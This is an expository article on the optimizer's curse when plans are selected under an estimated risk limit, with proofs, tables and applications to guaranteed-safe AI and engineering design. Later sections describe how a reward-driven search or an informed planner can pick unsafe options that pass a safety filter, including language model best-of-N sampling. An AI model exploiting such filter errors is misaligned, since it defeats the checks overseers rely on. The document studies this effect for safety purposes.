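# The optimizer's curse when plans are chosen under an estimated limit on harm

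## Risk limits, estimated harm and the optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to turn out worse than estimated. Suppose someone compares several options whose values they know only roughly, and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is high partly because the option is good and partly because of a lucky error, which does not carry over into the outcome. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that the chosen option disappoints on average even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average.

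Most writing on the optimizer's curse is about money, such as projects that earn less than forecast or oil fields that hold less oil than expected. The curse also matters for safety, because people often control a danger by setting a limit on its estimated probability and then letting someone look for the most useful option within that limit. If the estimates contain errors, that person can end up choosing an option that is more dangerous than estimated.

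### The decision problem

A planner, which may be a person or a program, has a set of plans to choose from. A plan can be a single action, a policy for acting over time, an engineering design or a portfolio of investments. Each plan x has a reward U(x), which the planner wants to be high, and a true risk p(x), the probability that carrying out x does harm. Someone with authority over the planner has fixed a risk limit L, say one in a thousand. The planner ought to solve this problem:

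maximize U(x) over all plans x with p(x) ≤ L.

But the planner cannot observe p(x). It has an estimated risk q(x), which comes from a model, a simulation or a batch of tests, and so it solves a different problem:

maximize U(x) over all plans x with q(x) ≤ L.

Suppose a plan has a true risk of one in two hundred and an estimated risk of one in two thousand, and the limit lies between them. A limit on true risk would exclude the plan, but a limit on estimated risk allows it. If dangerous plans also tend to offer higher rewards, as shortcuts often do, this plan has a good chance of being chosen. A safe plan wrongly rated dangerous is excluded, which sacrifices some reward.

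The limit can also apply to a quantity other than a probability. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), the planner wants the strategy with the best estimated outcome whose cost stays within a budget. The simplest rule compares each strategy's estimated mean cost with the budget, and the paper identifies this rule's weakness as an instance of the optimizer's curse. Rewards can be uncertain too. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how an AI policy trained toward high expected reward on limited or noisy feedback puts more and more probability on actions that seem better only because of estimation error. Following one source of error at a time is easier, so this section treats the reward as known and only the risk as estimated.

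### Guaranteed-safe AI

The problem arises in AI research in a proposal called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can find failures in an AI system, but that passing a test does not show that no failures remain and gives little evidence about conditions unlike those of the test. The paper proposes an alternative with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

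One of their examples is an AI agent that designs DNA and protein sequences. It would have to verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. This is an instance of the decision problem above, with many candidate sequences, some measure of each one's usefulness, an estimated risk and a limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the certificate they produce, from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the reported figure. Their definition also allows a looser guarantee, an *estimate* of an upper bound that converges as the computer runs for longer. If the computation stops after a finite time, this estimate is noisy, so a planner that searches over many such estimates is subject to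 the optimizer's curse.

A sound bound does not remove the problem either, because it is sound only relative to the world model. If the model is wrong about a plan, a flawless proof based on the model can be wrong about it too. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can and should represent its own uncertainty, and they illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a policy provably meets the specification within the model. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 percent, so small errors can quickly weaken a guarantee. More importantly here, ε has to hold for the policy the planner selects, and an error rate measured on ordinary behaviour may not apply to a policy that ranked highest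 in a long search.

The paper discusses the risks of search mainly in connection with the specification. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and warns that a proxy for harm may track actual harm in normal situations but diverge from it under optimization. The optimizer's curse is closely related, but it can occur even when the specification captures harm perfectly, because ordinary random error in the probabilities is enough to cause it.

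The best-known effort to build such a system has changed course since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, and Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to demonstrate AI in safety-critical industries behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only that way. Ammann writes in the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme dropped this plan because frontier AI advanced faster than the founders expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers came to look less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million from it into tools for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models would probably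 soon supply the abilities this strand was meant to develop. The applied work now concentrates on cybersecurity, and by September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several theory projects as closed and others as still running. The programme ends in late 2027. It has kept the idea of a risk limit, and Ammann's example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

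*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out an agenda for world models that are learned from experience but can still be analysed formally. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) instead writes the model as a program. If the designers have declared the dynamics symbolically and the accepted program reproduces them exactly, predicting the next state adds no error. Any remaining error comes from the specification or from perception, the translation of the real situation into the program's symbols. A planner can exploit a mistake in perception as easily as one in dynamics. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review that draws on 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, since errors in observation, memory, dynamics or evaluation can all lead to unsafe decisions. The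 optimizer's curse is one reason, because accuracy is an average over many situations and a planner's choices are not a random sample of them.

### What a "true" risk can mean

The true risk of a repeatable plan can be pictured as a frequency, such as the share of runs that end in a crash when a car performs the same braking manoeuvre a million times under the same conditions. But many of the plans that people worry about happen only once. Nobody can count outcomes for the release of one particular organism, so the probability of harm is a judgment, which raises the question of what that judgment could be wrong about.

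Smith and Winkler faced this question about values, and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints the page with their answer. They define the true value of an option as the expected value that analysts would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate is what analysts arrive at in practice, perhaps after a $50,000 consulting job when the full analysis would cost millions. In a footnote, they trace the idea to Matheson, who in 1968 wrote of probabilities or values "given by a complete analysis". They also note Tani's 1978 objection that "true" is the wrong word, since such a value is still subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows. Tani wrote of "authentic probabilities" instead. Smith and Winkler grant the concern but keep "true" because they consider it natural and already standard.

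Tani seems right about the word, but the mathematics requires less than the word suggests, only a fixed target and estimates that scatter around it. The result of a complete analysis can be that target. "The true risk of this plan exceeds the limit" then means that a complete analysis would have given a risk above the limit, which matters even if the harm can happen only once. This claim implies nothing about frequencies, and a complete analysis based on a mistaken theory would still be mistaken.

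On this reading, an estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero over repetitions of the estimating, rather than repetitions of the plan. These repetitions could be the different samples a tester might have drawn, the figures that equally competent consultants might have given, or the world models that the same training process might have produced. A planner usually sees only one of these. Any errors in that model are fixed by the time the search begins, so the search can find them.

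### Why small probabilities go into log-odds

A bell curve is a poor model of errors in small probabilities on the ordinary scale. If the true risk is 0.001 and an estimator may be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate can be as high as 0.01 or as low as 0.0001. Measured by subtraction, the upward error is ten times the size of the downward one. A bell curve wide enough to include the high estimate would also put a good share of the estimates below zero, which is impossible for a probability.

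The usual solution is to work with the log-odds of the risk, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of one half has log-odds of 0, one in a hundred about −4.6, one in a thousand about −6.9 and one in ten thousand about −9.2. The scale is unbounded in both directions. For small risks, a factor of ten is always a step of about 2.3, so a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate are errors of about the same size, and a normal distribution with constant spread is a sensible first model of the errors. Evidence is also additive on this scale. By Bayes' rule, a new observation shifts the log-odds by an amount that depends only on how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

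A risk estimate that is unbiased in log-odds is biased as a probability, and vice versa. Suppose the true risk is 0.001 and the estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The two errors cancel in log-odds, but the average estimated probability is about 0.005, five times the true risk. Conversely, if estimates of a small risk are right on average as probabilities, their log-odds are too low on average. Anyone who claims that a planner's risk estimates are unbiased therefore has to say on which scale.

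### The theorem

The central result takes only a few lines to prove. It is simplest for values, where high is good.

A planner chooses among n options whose true values, μ(1), …, μ(n), are fixed but unknown to the planner. The planner has estimates V(1), …, V(n), which are random because the process that produces them is noisy. They are unbiased, meaning that the expected value of V(i) is μ(i) for each option i. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate, labeled s. The disappointment is V(s) − μ(s), the selected option's estimate minus its true value. The theorem is that the expected disappointment is never negative.

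The proof is a chain of comparisons:

E[μ(s)] ≤ μ(b) = E[V(b)] ≤ E[V(s)].

The inequality on the left holds because the selected option's true value cannot exceed the best true value. The equality in the middle holds because every estimate is unbiased and b does not depend on the noise. The inequality on the right holds because the selected option has the highest estimate by definition, so its estimate is always at least as high as b's, and therefore also on average. Together, these steps give E[μ(s)] ≤ E[V(s)], which is the claim.

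The argument does not require the errors to be independent, normally distributed or equally large for all options. The expected disappointment is zero only if it is certain that the planner will select a truly best option and that no other estimate will exceed b's. Otherwise it is positive. Ben-Haim proves the same result by showing that, in every draw of the estimates, the disappointment is at least as large as the error in V(b), which averages zero.

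If a planner picks the plan with the *lowest* estimated risk, then by the same argument in reverse, that plan's true risk is on average at least as high as its estimate. With a risk limit, the planner instead rules out plans whose estimated risk is too high and chooses among the rest by reward, so the limit's effect on true risk needs a separate derivation.

The expected disappointment is easiest to calculate when all n options have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error, so the expected disappointment is the mean of the largest of n draws. If F is the probability that one draw falls below a given value and f is the density of one draw at that value, the largest draw has density n·Fⁿ⁻¹·f.

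| Number of equal options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The expected error in the chosen option's estimate grows fastest over the first few options. Going from one option to three adds 0.85 of a standard deviation, while going from ten to a hundred adds about one more. The error keeps growing as more options are considered, and a standard deviation can be large. Suppose a hundred plans all carry a true risk of one in a thousand, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, an error of a factor of about 2.7. The lowest estimate will on average be 2.51 below the true log-odds, which corresponds to an estimated risk of about one in twelve thousand for a plan that is as dangerous as the other ninety-nine.

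Equal options are in one sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also calculated the expected disappointment for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but the figures they first published were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the error to their simulation and thanked a reader, Tim Nieman, for noticing it. The expected disappointment is 0.54 for Δ = 1, not 0.22, and 0.21 for Δ = 2, not 0.05. It still shrinks as the options move apart, but much more slowly than in the original figures. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reproduce the old figures.

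The chain in the proof splits disappointment into the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best true value and the loss from selecting an option that isn't the best. The old figures left out the second part. With Δ = 2, the highest estimate exceeds the best true value by 0.05 on average, which is the figure the article printed. The planner also picks a wrong option about 8 percent of the time, nearly always the middle one, and loses 2 when it does. That adds 0.16, which is most of the corrected total of 0.21.

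### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea of the winner's curse came from competition for drilling rights. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell worked for Arco, an oil company that competed with others for leases on land and seabed that might or might not hold oil. In 1971 they published "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations" in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, calls it the seminal paper on the subject.

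*On Competitive Bidding* (1975) quotes their reasoning at length. Nobody knows how much a tract is worth, so every company bids on an estimate. The highest bidder tends to be a company that has overvalued the tract, so a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Even if its estimates are correct on average over all the tracts it bids on, they will be too high on the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* turned this hypothesis into a formal model and found that it holds much more generally than first proposed.

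All three men had started out as physicists. Capen later told AAPG Explorer that they had treated bids as lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the bids follow a bell curve. They saw this pattern in actual sales and expected it from theory, because it arises when many separate errors multiply together. The same idea underlies the use of log-odds for small risks. The men simulated the sales with random draws because their computers were too weak to calculate the exact integrals.

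They also saw that the number of rivals matters. A company that wins a tract against two or three others may feel fine about it, but one that beats fifty should feel "ill" (quoted in Thaler 1988).

Evidence from outside the oil industry came in the 1980s from an experiment, described by Thaler, in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to MBA students at Boston University. They ran 48 auctions in 12 classes. Each jar was worth $8, which the students did not know. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2. In theory, selecting the highest bid can lead to overpayment even when estimates are correct on average, and here it did so even though the average estimate was more than a third too low.

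Meanwhile, writers on corporate finance had noticed that the curse can arise without rival bidders. A firm that evaluates its own investment projects has nobody to outbid, but it adopts the projects with high estimated values and drops those with low ones. Rasmusen (1992) credits Brown, in 1974 and 1978, and Smidt, in 1979, with observing that the estimates for adopted projects will therefore look overoptimistic. Miller later used examples to argue that managers should lean toward conservative figures. Brown's observation is the one that matters for planners, because it applies to a single organization choosing among its own options.

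Smith and Winkler follow Harrison and March, who wrote about organizations in 1984, in calling a realized value minus its estimate the "postdecision surprise", which is elation if positive and disappointment if negative. In 2006, Smith and Winkler added the general theorem, a name for the effect, a measure of its size and a Bayesian method, which they called "disciplined skepticism", for correcting the estimates. They thought the effect was poorly understood in their own field and suggested that it may be part of why executives distrust the analyses they receive.

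Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently published a paper in 2007 on the same bias in decision trees. An analyst who picks the better-looking branch at each of many decision points and then averages the results overvalues the whole tree. Gelman counts three citations of the paper in about twenty years and partly blames its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". The idea reached AI through a textbook, the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, from which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes its illustration.

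### Neighbouring effects

The winner's curse has the same mathematical structure as the optimizer's curse, as Gelman told a reader who had equated them, but they differ in who holds the estimates. In an auction, many bidders each hold one estimate of a single prize, and competition selects the winner, whereas a single planner holds estimates of many plans and chooses among them. A bidder can protect itself by bidding less, by an amount that depends on what its rivals are likely to do. A planner has no rivals to consider, but it can generate as many candidates as its computer allows. Because overestimation tends to grow with the number of estimates compared, a program that compares fifty thousand plans is in a worse position than the winner of an auction with fifty rival bidders.

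Regression to the mean is an older and broader idea than the optimizer's curse. Students with the top marks in one exam tend to do less well in the next, and students with the lowest marks tend to do better, even if no one chooses anything. This requires a population with an average for the marks to move toward, whereas the optimizer's curse theorem holds even for three fixed options that have nothing in common. Both ideas apply when the options come from a known population. The Bayesian correction then uses that population's average to work out how far to discount a striking estimate.

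The connection also resolves a puzzle that troubled another of Gelman's readers, which was how choosing among estimates can create a bias if each one is a correct expected value. An estimate is unbiased if its errors cancel on average when the estimation is repeated many times with the true value fixed. A planner needs the true value to equal the estimate on average, given the estimates it has. Estimates with this second property would not lead to disappointment on average, however the planner used them to choose. Unbiased estimates generally lack this property, so choosing among them can create a bias.

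When results fall short, people tend to suspect deliberate optimism, and sometimes they are right. Rasmusen reports a survey in which 80 percent of respondents thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Of these, 37 percent thought the overstatement was intentional and 36 percent blamed inexperience. Selection can also make results fall short of forecasts, even when the forecasters are honest and competent, and the proposals that people see have probably already survived an earlier round of selection.

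Good records of how the rejected options turned out could distinguish a forecaster who inflates every estimate from the optimizer's curse. Such a forecaster will have inflated the estimates for the rejected options too. Under the optimizer's curse, the errors over all options cancel, so if the selected option's estimate is too high, the estimates for the rejected options must on average be too low. With ten equal options, on average the winner's estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations and the other nine are too low by about 0.17. But rejected projects are rarely built and rejected plans are rarely carried out, so the records needed to clear the forecaster usually do not exist.

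In an ordinary decision, the curse can be fairly harmless. Gelman stresses that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to take its estimate at face value. Under a risk limit, that mistake matters more because the estimate determines whether a plan may go ahead at all. A plan with a true risk of one in two hundred will pass a limit of one in a thousand if its risk is underestimated by a factor of five or more.

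## What selection under a risk limit does to true risk

Selection can make risk estimates too low without making the chosen plans break the limit. Three claims about plans chosen under a risk limit are easy to confuse:

- Chosen plans have a higher true risk, on average, than their estimated risk.
- Chosen plans have a higher true risk, on average, than the limit.
- A given chosen plan probably breaks the limit.

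The optimizer's curse concerns the gap between estimated and true risk, so on its own it supports only the claim that the estimates are too low. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, and a planner keeps choosing plans with an estimated risk of 0.01 percent and a true risk of 0.03 percent. The estimates are too low by a factor of three, but the true risk is still less than a thirtieth of the limit.

The average true risk of the chosen plans doesn't show how many of them break the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 percent. If nine chosen plans in ten have a true risk of 0.1 percent and the tenth has a true risk of 20 percent, the average is about 2 percent, twice the limit, although nearly all the plans comply. If nine in ten have a true risk of 1.05 percent and the tenth has 0.05 percent, the average is within the limit although nearly all the plans break it. An insurer who pays for every accident would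 care about the average, while an inspector who checks plans one by one would care about the share that break the limit. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses "selected risk" to mean the probability that an optimizer returns a plan that violates the true constraint.

### Why the estimates of passing plans are too low

A plan has true log-odds of harm θ and estimated log-odds y, and the limit has log-odds t. The estimate is y = θ + error, where the error averages zero. A plan passes if y ≤ t.

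If we estimated a single plan's risk many times, with θ fixed, the plan would pass only when the error was at or below t − θ. The errors average zero overall, so those at or below any cutoff average less than zero, or exactly zero if the cutoff excludes none of them. The plan's estimate is therefore too low on average when it passes. This is true of every plan, so it is true of passing plans as a group, whether or not the errors follow a bell curve and even if plans are never compared with each other.

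Marks (2013) calls this effect the satisficer's curse, after the economist's term for someone who accepts anything good enough. He defines it for values, as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, and he considers it more general than either the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The effect is general, but it can be tiny. A very safe plan passes whatever the error in its estimate, so its passing is almost no evidence about that error, whereas a dangerous plan passes only with a large error in its favour. A pass is therefore more worrying when there were more dangerous plans to begin with.

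### What an estimate at the limit means

To go from errors to true risks, the model needs a population of plans. Suppose that the true log-odds in the population follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and that the errors are independent of the true values and normal with variance e². The estimates then have variance s² + e². The fraction of this variance that comes from real differences between plans is

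b = s² / (s² + e²).

If b is close to 1, the estimates mostly reflect the truth, and if b is close to 0 they are mostly noise. Given an estimate y, the true log-odds are again normally distributed, with

mean = b·y + (1 − b)·m and variance = b·e².

Rasmusen uses the same formulas for the profits of investment projects. The expected true value is a weighted average of the estimate and the population mean, and the noisier the estimate, the more weight the mean gets. Rasmusen also shows that the expected true value lies between the estimate and the mean under weaker assumptions than normality. This holds if the distributions of true values and errors are symmetric and either flat or single-peaked, and the errors range at least as widely as the true values.

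For a plan with an estimate exactly at the limit, y = t, the mean becomes

t + (1 − b)(m − t).

The plan is probably riskier than its estimate if the population's mean risk, m, is above the limit, t, and probably safer than its estimate if m is below t. The second case is the opposite of the usual worry about the optimizer's curse, which is that the chosen plan is riskier than estimated.

This is consistent with the result that passing plans have estimates that are too low on average. In a safe population, plans with estimates between m and t are on average safer than they look, and plans with estimates below m are on average riskier than they look. The average error of all passing plans is (1 − b) times the difference between their average estimate and m. Removing the highest estimates pulls the average estimate below m, so the average error is negative in any population. In a safe population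 it is close to zero because the limit removes few plans.

Suppose the limit is 1 percent, or −4.60 in log-odds, and s² = e² = 1, so that b is one half. Suppose also that comparable plans have a median risk of 10 percent, or −2.20 in log-odds. A plan estimated at exactly 1 percent then has expected true log-odds of −3.40, halfway between the two, which corresponds to a risk of about 3.2 percent. The plan's true log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.71, the square root of one half, around this value. The limit is 1.2 lower, or about 1.7 standard deviations, so the plan has about a 95 percent chance of exceeding it.

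Now suppose comparable plans have a median risk of 0.1 percent, or −6.91 in log-odds. The same estimate of 1 percent then gives a true risk of about 0.3 percent, or −5.75 in log-odds, and the plan has about a 5 percent chance of breaking the limit. The table below also gives figures for all the plans that pass. In the table, "typical" means the average log-odds converted back into a probability.

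| With a limit of 1% | Comparable plans have median risk 0.1% | Comparable plans have median risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans that pass | 95% | 4.5% |
| Typical estimated risk of passing plans | 0.086% | 0.56% |
| Typical true risk of passing plans | 0.092% | 2.4% |
| Share of passing plans that break the limit | 0.4% | 89% |
| Median true risk of a plan estimated at exactly 1% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
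| Chance that a plan estimated at exactly 1% breaks the limit | 5% | 95% |

The risk estimates for passing plans are too low in both columns. With the safe population, the error is about 8 percent, too small to notice, and only one passing plan in 250 breaks the limit. With the risky population, the estimates are too low by a factor of more than four, and all three claims are true.

The figures of 3.2 and 0.3 percent are medians, which are suited to judging whether a plan breaks the limit. The average risks are higher, at about 4.0 and 0.4 percent, because errors that cancel in log-odds do not cancel when converted to probabilities. The averages are the right figures for estimating how many accidents to expect.

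A plan from the risky population is more likely than not to comply with the limit only if its estimated risk is below about 0.09 percent, less than a tenth of the limit.

### Why the reward matters

The result of this calculation depends on m, and it is easy to use the wrong value. The planner picks the plan with the highest reward among those that pass, so if high-reward plans tend to be dangerous, m should be the mean for plans with that reward. Suppose a large collection of plans has a median risk of 0.1 percent, but the plans with the highest rewards have a median risk of 10 percent. A supervisor who bases m on the whole collection will conclude that an estimate of 1 percent means a true risk of 0.3 percent. Basing m on the high-reward plans gives the correct figure of 3.2 percent, ten times as high.

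If the errors of different plans are independent and the planner chooses using only rewards and estimated risks, then the chosen plan's true risk has the same distribution as that of any other plan with the same reward and estimated risk, regardless of how many plans the planner considered. A longer search matters because it finds plans with higher rewards, and those plans may come from a riskier population.

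Reward also affects where the estimates fall. Most plans in the risky population have estimated risks above the limit, so those that pass come from the lower edge of the distribution and bunch just below the limit, with a typical estimate of 0.56 percent. Passing plans from the safe population typically have estimates less than a tenth of the limit. Bunching is stronger if the planner can adjust a plan gradually, say by running a reactor slightly hotter, because it will keep trading safety for reward until the estimate reaches the limit. In one part of Thind and colleagues' experiments, the chosen plan lay on the boundary of the learned constraint in 64 percent of cases for one chemical plant and 70 percent for another.

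When a chosen plan is close to the limit, more data does not always make it less likely to exceed that limit. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, studies a government that wants to choose who is eligible for a welfare programme, so as to do the most good within a budget, but has to estimate the cost from an experiment. (*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* treats the related problem of limiting the probability of an overrun.) The obvious method is to treat the estimated cost as the true cost. Sun proves that, even in large samples, this method does not stay within the budget reliably across all plausible distributions of costs and benefits. At any sample size, the most attractive eligibility rule may exceed the budget by less than the error in the estimate, and its estimated cost will then fall within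 the budget about half the time. More data shrinks the overrun but does not necessarily make it less likely, which is another reason to consider the size of an overrun separately from its probability.

Thind and colleagues measured how often chosen designs violated the true constraint in three engineering problems. A methane reactor had to produce enough benzene, a chemical plant had to produce enough of its product, and the water network of Hanoi had to maintain enough pressure at every junction. In each problem, a learned model replaced the true constraint, an optimizer found the lowest-cost design that satisfied the model, and a simulator then checked the design. Across 1,000 different cost functions per problem, 49 percent of the chosen designs for the reactor violated the true constraint, as did 37 percent for the plant and 51 percent for the water network. The models were trained to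 give conservative predictions at most of their training points, so a general tendency to underestimate risk cannot explain these rates.

Adding a safety margin barely reduced the violation rates, which fell to 49, 35 and 49 percent, even though the margin covered the model's error for about 90 percent of random designs. In a further study of the reactor and the plant, the margin covered the error for at least 89 percent of random designs in all 30 runs, but in the worst run it did so for only 17 percent of the chosen designs.

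Bunching could explain this if the learned model were inaccurate near the boundary. To check, Thind and colleagues collected random designs as close to the boundary as the chosen ones. In almost every run, the margin covered the random designs more often than the chosen ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Which designs the optimizer chooses therefore matters, in addition to how close they are to the boundary. When the researchers added a strong penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a fixed safe design, the margin covered all the chosen designs in 28 of the 30 runs.

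They also give a small example in which the margin is useless. A design consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and is safe if u + v is at most 1. The learned constraint ignores u and only requires that v be at most 1. Its error is then exactly u, so a margin of 0.9 covers the error for 90 percent of random designs. This margin requires v to be at most 0.1. Suppose every planner maximizes v, so all of them choose v = 0.1, which is safe as long as u is at most 0.9. Planners that also maximize u choose u = 1, which makes the design unsafe, and planners that minimize u choose u = 0, which keeps it safe. The share of unsafe designs is therefore the share of planners that maximize u, which can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Raising the margin to cover 99 percent of random designs would not change that share.

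### Three routes to an underestimated plan

A plan whose estimated risk is too low can get chosen through blind filtering, a search for reward, or the planner's knowledge of where the model is wrong. These cases can look the same from outside, but the expected true risk differs between them.

In blind filtering, the planner accepts whatever passes, or chooses among the passing plans by something unrelated to risk, such as a coin toss, so its choices are a random sample of the passing plans. The satisficer's curse applies in full, but it gets no worse as the number of candidates grows.

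A reward-driven search can do worse or better than that. *Conformal Policy Control* warns that choosing the most aggressively optimized policy that still looks safe favours risk estimates that are too low. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, separate this effect from blind filtering. They study a common way of running a language model, which samples N responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response that a reward model scores highest. They call the unsafe responses that pass the filter "contamination", and the reward model's extra tendency to favour them "amplification".

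In their simulated example, 39 percent of all candidates are safe and pass, 1 percent are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. A random choice among the passing candidates is unsafe about 2.5 percent of the time, however many there are. The unsafe ones have lower true rewards, but the errors in their estimated rewards have five times the standard deviation, so a few of them get very high scores. When the system picks the highest score, the share of unsafe choices rises from 2.3 percent with one candidate to 99.96 percent with 8,192. In general, the result depends on which kind of candidate has more of the extreme scores. If 1 percent of all samples are unsafe responses that pass and outscore every safe response, the system will return an unsafe response at least 63 percent of the time with 100 samples and 99 percent with 500.

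Results with real language models were milder and mixed in direction. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections designed to provoke harmful answers and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate classifier judged which were actually unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1 percent with one sample to 13.4 percent with 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8 percent. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were identical in both cases. With 256 samples, only unsafe responses passed the filter in 1.6 percent of cases under either reward model. The difference came from cases where both safe and unsafe responses passed, in which Beaver ranked an unsafe response highest 11.7 percent of the time and Skywork 5.3 percent. The classifier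 makes mistakes too, so these percentages are approximate, but its mistakes cannot explain why the unsafe share rose with one reward model and fell with the other.

In terms of the normal model, a plan's reward is evidence about which population it came from. A high Beaver score indicated a riskier population, while a high Skywork score indicated a safer one. Searching harder for reward is therefore dangerous only if plans with higher reward tend to have higher hidden risk. They probably do in many applications, because precautions take time and money, but a planner's supervisor can investigate this empirically.

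A planner that knows where the model errs is harder to deal with, because it chooses using information that the supervisor lacks. If a hundred plans from the safe population, where the median risk is 0.1 percent, all have an estimated risk of exactly 1 percent and the same estimated reward, each has a median true risk of about 0.3 percent and about a 5 percent chance of breaking the limit. A planner that picked one at random would probably stay within the limit. But at least one of the hundred almost certainly breaks it, and the riskiest will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the group's mean, which corresponds to a true risk of about 1.8 percent. A planner that can recognise that plan and profits from its risk will choose it. A trader may be in this position if the bank's risk model omits a danger that is profitable to take on.

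The supervisor's calculation fails here even if it uses the right population and conditions on the reward, because it assumes that plans with the same reward and estimate are interchangeable, which they are not to an informed planner. The planner need not be a person or intend to deceive anyone. A program that gets feedback about outcomes over many rounds could learn which kinds of plan both pass the filter and earn the rewards that come with danger. The theory of Wachi and colleagues covers only independent samples that the system filters once. They suggest that adaptive procedures, which use earlier scores to guide the next candidates, may amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

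### A bias that needs no selection

Harm can also occur more often than the stated limit allows when nobody has chosen between plans. In *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010) consider systems that fail when a random quantity exceeds a threshold, as when a flood tops a dyke or losses exceed an insurer's capital. Someone sets the threshold to keep the probability of failure at, say, 1 percent, but has to estimate the distribution from limited data. Averaged over the data sets they might have had, the probability of failure is higher than 1 percent.

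Their simplest case is an insurer whose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean M. The probability that a loss exceeds the capital c is exp(−c/M), so the insurer needs capital of M·ln(100), about 4.6 times the mean loss. It does not know M and uses the average A of n past losses instead. This average is unbiased, so the capital it holds is right on average. The probability of failure, however, is exp(−4.6·A/M), and errors in A do not cancel on that scale. If A is 30 percent too low, the probability of failure rises from 1 percent to 4 percent. If A is 30 percent too high, it falls only to 0.25 percent. Averaging over all possible samples gives

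probability of failure = (1 + ln(100)/n)⁻ⁿ.

When losses are exponentially distributed and the stated probability is 1 percent, the real probability is 2.26 percent with ten past losses and 1.11 percent with a hundred. If losses are instead normally distributed, with unknown mean and spread, the real probability is 3.23 percent with ten observations and 1.17 percent with a hundred. The relative error grows as the limit gets stricter. With ten observations and a stated probability of one in a thousand, the real probability is about five in a thousand in the exponential case and ten in a thousand in the normal case.

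Gerrard and Tsanakas show that heavy-tailed losses, where disasters can be enormous, don't necessarily make this worse. The formula is the same for the exponential distribution, which has a light tail, and the one-parameter Pareto distribution, which has a heavy one, because applying the same increasing transformation to every loss turns one distribution into the other. In their examples, the number of unknown parameters and the quality of the estimation method matter more than the heaviness of the tail.

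Banks face the same problem with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a stated small probability over a given period. *See the error of your VARs*, an article on Risk.net, reports that when a 95 percent value-at-risk is calculated from the volatility in a sample of past returns, losses exceed it about 6 or 7 percent of the time instead of 5. David Frank of Bloomberg says in the article that this happens because firms use an unbiased estimator of the variance to estimate the tail, which is a different quantity.

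Unlike the effect of selection, this bias is present even with a single plan and does not depend on whether comparable plans are safe or dangerous. Checking plans that no optimizer has chosen can reveal it. If harm is more frequent than stated among those plans, selection cannot be the reason. In the experiments of Thind and colleagues, the safety margin covered random designs about as often as intended, so the failures at the chosen designs came from selection.

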